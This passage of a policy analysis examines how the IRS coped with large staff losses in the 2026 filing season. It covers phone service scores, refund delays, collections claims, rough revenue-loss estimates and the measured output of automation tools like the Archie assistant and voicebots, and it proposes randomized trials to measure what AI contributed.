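| Callers who get no help | 35 | 43 |

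Fewer callers reach an employee and more get no help, but the score rises by 13 points because the queue is shorter.

The actual score fell from 87 percent to 73 percent in 2026. The IRS still met its goal because it had lowered it from 85 to 70 percent. It also replaced Level of Service with a similar measure, the Assistor Service Rate, which includes live chat. The two formulas gave nearly the same result for the season, 72.5 and 72.6 percent, so the change did not hide the decline.

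A bigger problem is that the score leaves out many calls. It covers about 30 of the IRS's roughly 100 phone lines, and even on those lines, employees answered only 21 percent of all calls. The score excludes two of the three busiest lines. On the line for people who owe tax, employees answered 31 percent of calls, after an average wait of 45 minutes. On the line for people who must prove their identity to get a refund, they answered 19 percent.

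TIGTA developed a broader measure, Level of Access, which counts everyone who calls during opening hours. In TIGTA's *Interim Results of the 2026 Filing Season* (2026), the measure was 44 percent at the end of February, up from 30 percent in 2025, even though employees had answered 3.2 million calls, down from 4.5 million. Automation may have improved access, but the true change is unknown because the 2025 figure left out calls handled by the new voicebots.

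### Refund delays and backlogs

Most people got their refunds on time. The IRS suspended more than 14 million individual returns during processing, and about 1.1 million taxpayers waited longer than the normal processing time for a refund. On average, they waited about five and a half weeks.

Some of the worst delays in 2026 happened because the IRS was carrying out an executive order to phase out paper checks, and had little to do with staffing or AI. The IRS usually mailed a paper refund check within about a week in 2025, but in 2026 many people who had not given valid bank details waited about six weeks.

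The backlog figures are mixed. The number of pending letters fell by 11 percent, and the share of them that were late fell from 64 to 59 percent. But the number of returns stuck partway through processing rose from 3.4 million to 5.4 million.

The move to scanning paper returns may explain part of that rise in suspensions. Employees who process a paper return by hand can correct certain problems as they go. The scanning contractors can't, so those problems reach IRS employees later. Scanning accuracy also fell from 92 percent in 2024 to 87 percent in 2025 and 85 percent in 2026. Suspected identity theft and taxpayers' own mistakes cause many suspensions too. Still, the National Taxpayer Advocate warned that the IRS may be moving work from one stage to another instead of eliminating it.

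### Did collections stay "robust"?

Bessent's claim was about collections, so the quality of phone service would not prove or disprove it. Whether he was right depends on which kind of collections he meant.

Total receipts are all the taxes that people and businesses pay. Employers withhold much of this money from wages, and taxpayers send in most of the rest without IRS enforcement. Receipts rise and fall mainly with wages, profits and tax rates. Enforcement revenue is the much smaller amount that the IRS brings in through audits, collection notices and similar work.

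In a made-up example, the IRS receives $4,900 billion in voluntary payments and $100 billion from enforcement. The next year, economic growth raises voluntary payments by 4 percent, to $5,096 billion, while enforcement revenue falls by a quarter, to $75 billion. Total receipts still rise by more than 3 percent. A Treasury Secretary could truthfully call collections robust, even though enforcement revenue fell by $25 billion.

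Rising receipts would therefore be almost no evidence of whether AI had replaced auditors. A fair test would compare audits before and after the cuts: how many the IRS opened and closed, how much tax they produced, and how much the IRS actually collected. It would also separate audits by type, since the IRS could raise the total by doing fewer difficult audits and more simple ones by mail.

It is too early to tell whether AI has made up for the lost staff. Fiscal year 2026, the first full year after most of the departures, ended in September 2026, and its complete audit and enforcement results do not appear to be public yet. Even those results will partly reflect work that employees did before they left, because audits of large businesses often take more than a year and collecting the money can take longer.

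The available evidence is mostly about capacity, and it is not encouraging. The IRS lost a third of its revenue agents. In the 2026 filing season, about 2.3 million calls to the line for people who owe tax did not reach an employee. Many of those callers wanted to arrange payment, so the agency missed chances to collect from people who were trying to cooperate. Taxpayers also set up about 151,000 payment plans online by the end of March.

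Early figures on refund fraud can be misleading. By late February 2026, the IRS had confirmed about 19,000 returns as identity theft, three times as many as a year earlier. Officials told the Treasury's tax inspector general that the IRS had selected unusually few returns for review in early 2025. By mid-April, the National Taxpayer Advocate reported 59,000 confirmed cases, down from 68,000 a year earlier.

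### How much revenue could the cuts cost?

Any estimate depends on how much tax the departed employees would have brought in. According to TIGTA's 2025 audit of the IRS's AI models, the IRS estimated that moving 14 people to auditing could add about $26 million a year in tax assessments, or nearly $1.9 million per person. As a rough estimate, if each of the 3,864 revenue agents who left had been equally productive, their departure would reduce assessments by about $7 billion a year.

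This figure could be far off in either direction. It may be too high because the IRS does not collect all the tax it assesses, and because an agency with fewer auditors can drop its least promising cases first. It may be too low because it leaves out tax examiners and collection staff, and because people may cheat more when they expect fewer audits. Agents who handle the largest cases can also bring in much more than the average.

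If a third fewer agents carry out a third fewer audits, each remaining audit must bring in about 50 percent more tax to make up the difference. Using AI to choose which returns to audit could provide some of that increase. But no published result shows an IRS model improving audits by nearly that much, and 33 of the first 36 cases closed under the AI model for large partnerships ended with no change to the return.

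### What else filled the gap?

In 2026 the IRS relied heavily on contractors to do the work of the staff it had lost. They processed more than four times as many paper business returns as the agency's own staff, FedScoop reported. The unit that processes returns ended the filing season with about 8,100 employees, 18 percent fewer than a year earlier, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

The employees the IRS had reassigned from other units were slower to help. About 800 of them needed roughly 11 weeks of training before they could work on amended returns, so the agency did not expect much from them until May, after the filing season had ended. Managers also planned to use more overtime.

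The IRS also saved labor by offering less service. It fully staffed 42 of its 353 walk-in offices, down from 102 the year before, and provided 38 percent fewer hours of in-person help.

The largest saving of staff time with a published figure came from changing schedules and accepting longer waits for callers, not from using AI. To meet its old phone target, the IRS had assigned so many employees to the phones that they spent over a million hours of the 2025 season waiting for calls. Collins had recommended a lower target so that they could work on letters and other cases instead. In 2026 idle time fell to about 333,000 hours. That freed at least 667,000 hours, equal to the time of about 1,100 full-time employees over a 15-week season.

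### Has anyone measured the staff time that AI saved?

There appears to be no public measure of how many staff hours any IRS AI tool has saved since the cuts. The closest figure is an older one, the 14 people whom a model freed to do audits. GAO has recommended that the IRS measure what each AI tool achieves, and that recommendation is still open.

Instead, the IRS publishes counts of output. A tool called FixERS corrects certain errors on tax returns by following the steps an employee would take. By late February 2026, the IRS had sent it 211,570 returns, and FixERS had resolved 51 percent of the errors and passed the rest to employees. Another system processed 36,159 amended returns between July 2025 and late March 2026. TIGTA does not describe either system as AI, and they may only follow fixed rules.

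In 2024, IRS employees doing similar work closed an average of 1.21 cases an hour. At that rate, the 36,159 amended returns would have taken them about 30,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for 14 people. The system probably saved less time than that, because it presumably handles the easiest cases.

The IRS's newest AI tool for phone staff, called Archie, searches the agency's manual and answers questions about it. More than 9,000 employees had access by early March 2026, and about 12,000 by May. But using it is optional, and nobody has published how often employees use it or whether it shortens their calls.

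### Why AI might replace more staff

The 2026 filing season was in some ways an unfair test of AI. Phone staff got Archie only in the weeks before mid-February. The IRS was not using its agentic tools for mail and cloud computing, and in November it was still testing the one for fraud cases. If these tools work well, they could save much more time in 2027.

The best AI models of late 2026 are also far more capable than those available when Bessent testified, especially at writing software and working through long documents, two of the IRS's biggest needs. Better models could help a small team replace old code, and could read the letters and supporting documents that employees now sort through by hand.

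Much of the agency's work is also routine. Many callers want to know where their refund is or how to set up a payment plan. A voicebot that completed a third of its calls instead of 17 percent would have handled about 4 million more calls in the 2026 season, more than enough to make up for the 2.5 million fewer that employees answered.

Automation has helped with some harder tasks. In the 2026 season, the IRS used its own records to clear and release 269,000 refunds it had held for suspected identity theft, up from 24,000 the year before. The taxpayers didn't have to do anything, which saved them a call to one of the agency's worst phone lines. The National Taxpayer Advocate does not say whether AI was responsible.

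### Why it might not

The strongest evidence against Bessent's prediction is that losing staff delayed some of the automation. IRS officials partly blamed the loss of experienced IT purchasing staff for the late start of the agency's paper-return systems in 2026. TIGTA had warned in *Final Results of the 2025 Filing Season* (2025) that the agency would have fewer IT resources to update its systems in time. However, the IRS did program the new tax law into its main systems.

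About 46 percent of callers who reached an IRS voicebot in 2026 transferred to an employee, and another 14 percent disconnected. Even with better bots, the IRS would need employees for the calls the bots couldn't handle, which would probably be longer and more complicated on average.

More than 500,000 victims of identity theft were waiting an average of about 20 months for the IRS to resolve their cases. The employees who investigate these cases need extensive training, but they spent 15 percent of their time in the filing season answering phones. The average time to close a case fell from 630 days in fiscal year 2025 to 600 in the first part of 2026. Collins could not tell whether the delays came from too few staff or from inefficient procedures. AI would help more with inefficient procedures than with a staff shortage if the remaining steps still required an experienced employee's judgment.

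A model can choose better returns to audit, but an employee still has to question the taxpayer, examine the records and defend the result on appeal. Many of the employees who knew how to do this have left, and AI cannot easily learn skills they never wrote down.

### How to find out what AI contributed

Comparing 2025 with 2026 can't isolate AI's effect because too many other things changed. Testing one tool at a time would be a better method.

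Archie would be a good tool to test first. The IRS could randomly choose which phone employees get early access, then compare them with the employees still waiting, on the same phone lines. It should measure call length, answer accuracy and how often taxpayers have to call again. Random selection matters because employees who choose to use an optional tool may already be faster or more confident than those who don't.

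Even a small effect would be worth knowing about, because employees answered 6.9 million calls on the main service lines in the 2026 season. If Archie saved one minute on each call, it would free 115,000 hours, the work of about 190 full-time employees over 15 weeks. The unit that answers those calls was about 1,200 people short of its approved hiring in late February. To cover that shortage, Archie would have to save more than six minutes per call.

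The IRS could randomly split similar returns into two groups, then use the old formula to choose audits from one and an AI model to choose them from the other. Auditors would examine the chosen returns without knowing which method had picked them. The agency could then compare the tax collected per hour of work in each group, to distinguish the effect of the selection method from the effect of having fewer auditors.

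The IRS could then add up the hours each tool saved and subtract the time employees spent checking its output, correcting its mistakes and keeping it running. The roughly 28,000 people the agency lost between the two filing seasons would have been paid for about 58 million hours a year. Not all of their work needed replacing, but that total gives a sense of how much time AI would have to save to make up for most of the lost staff.
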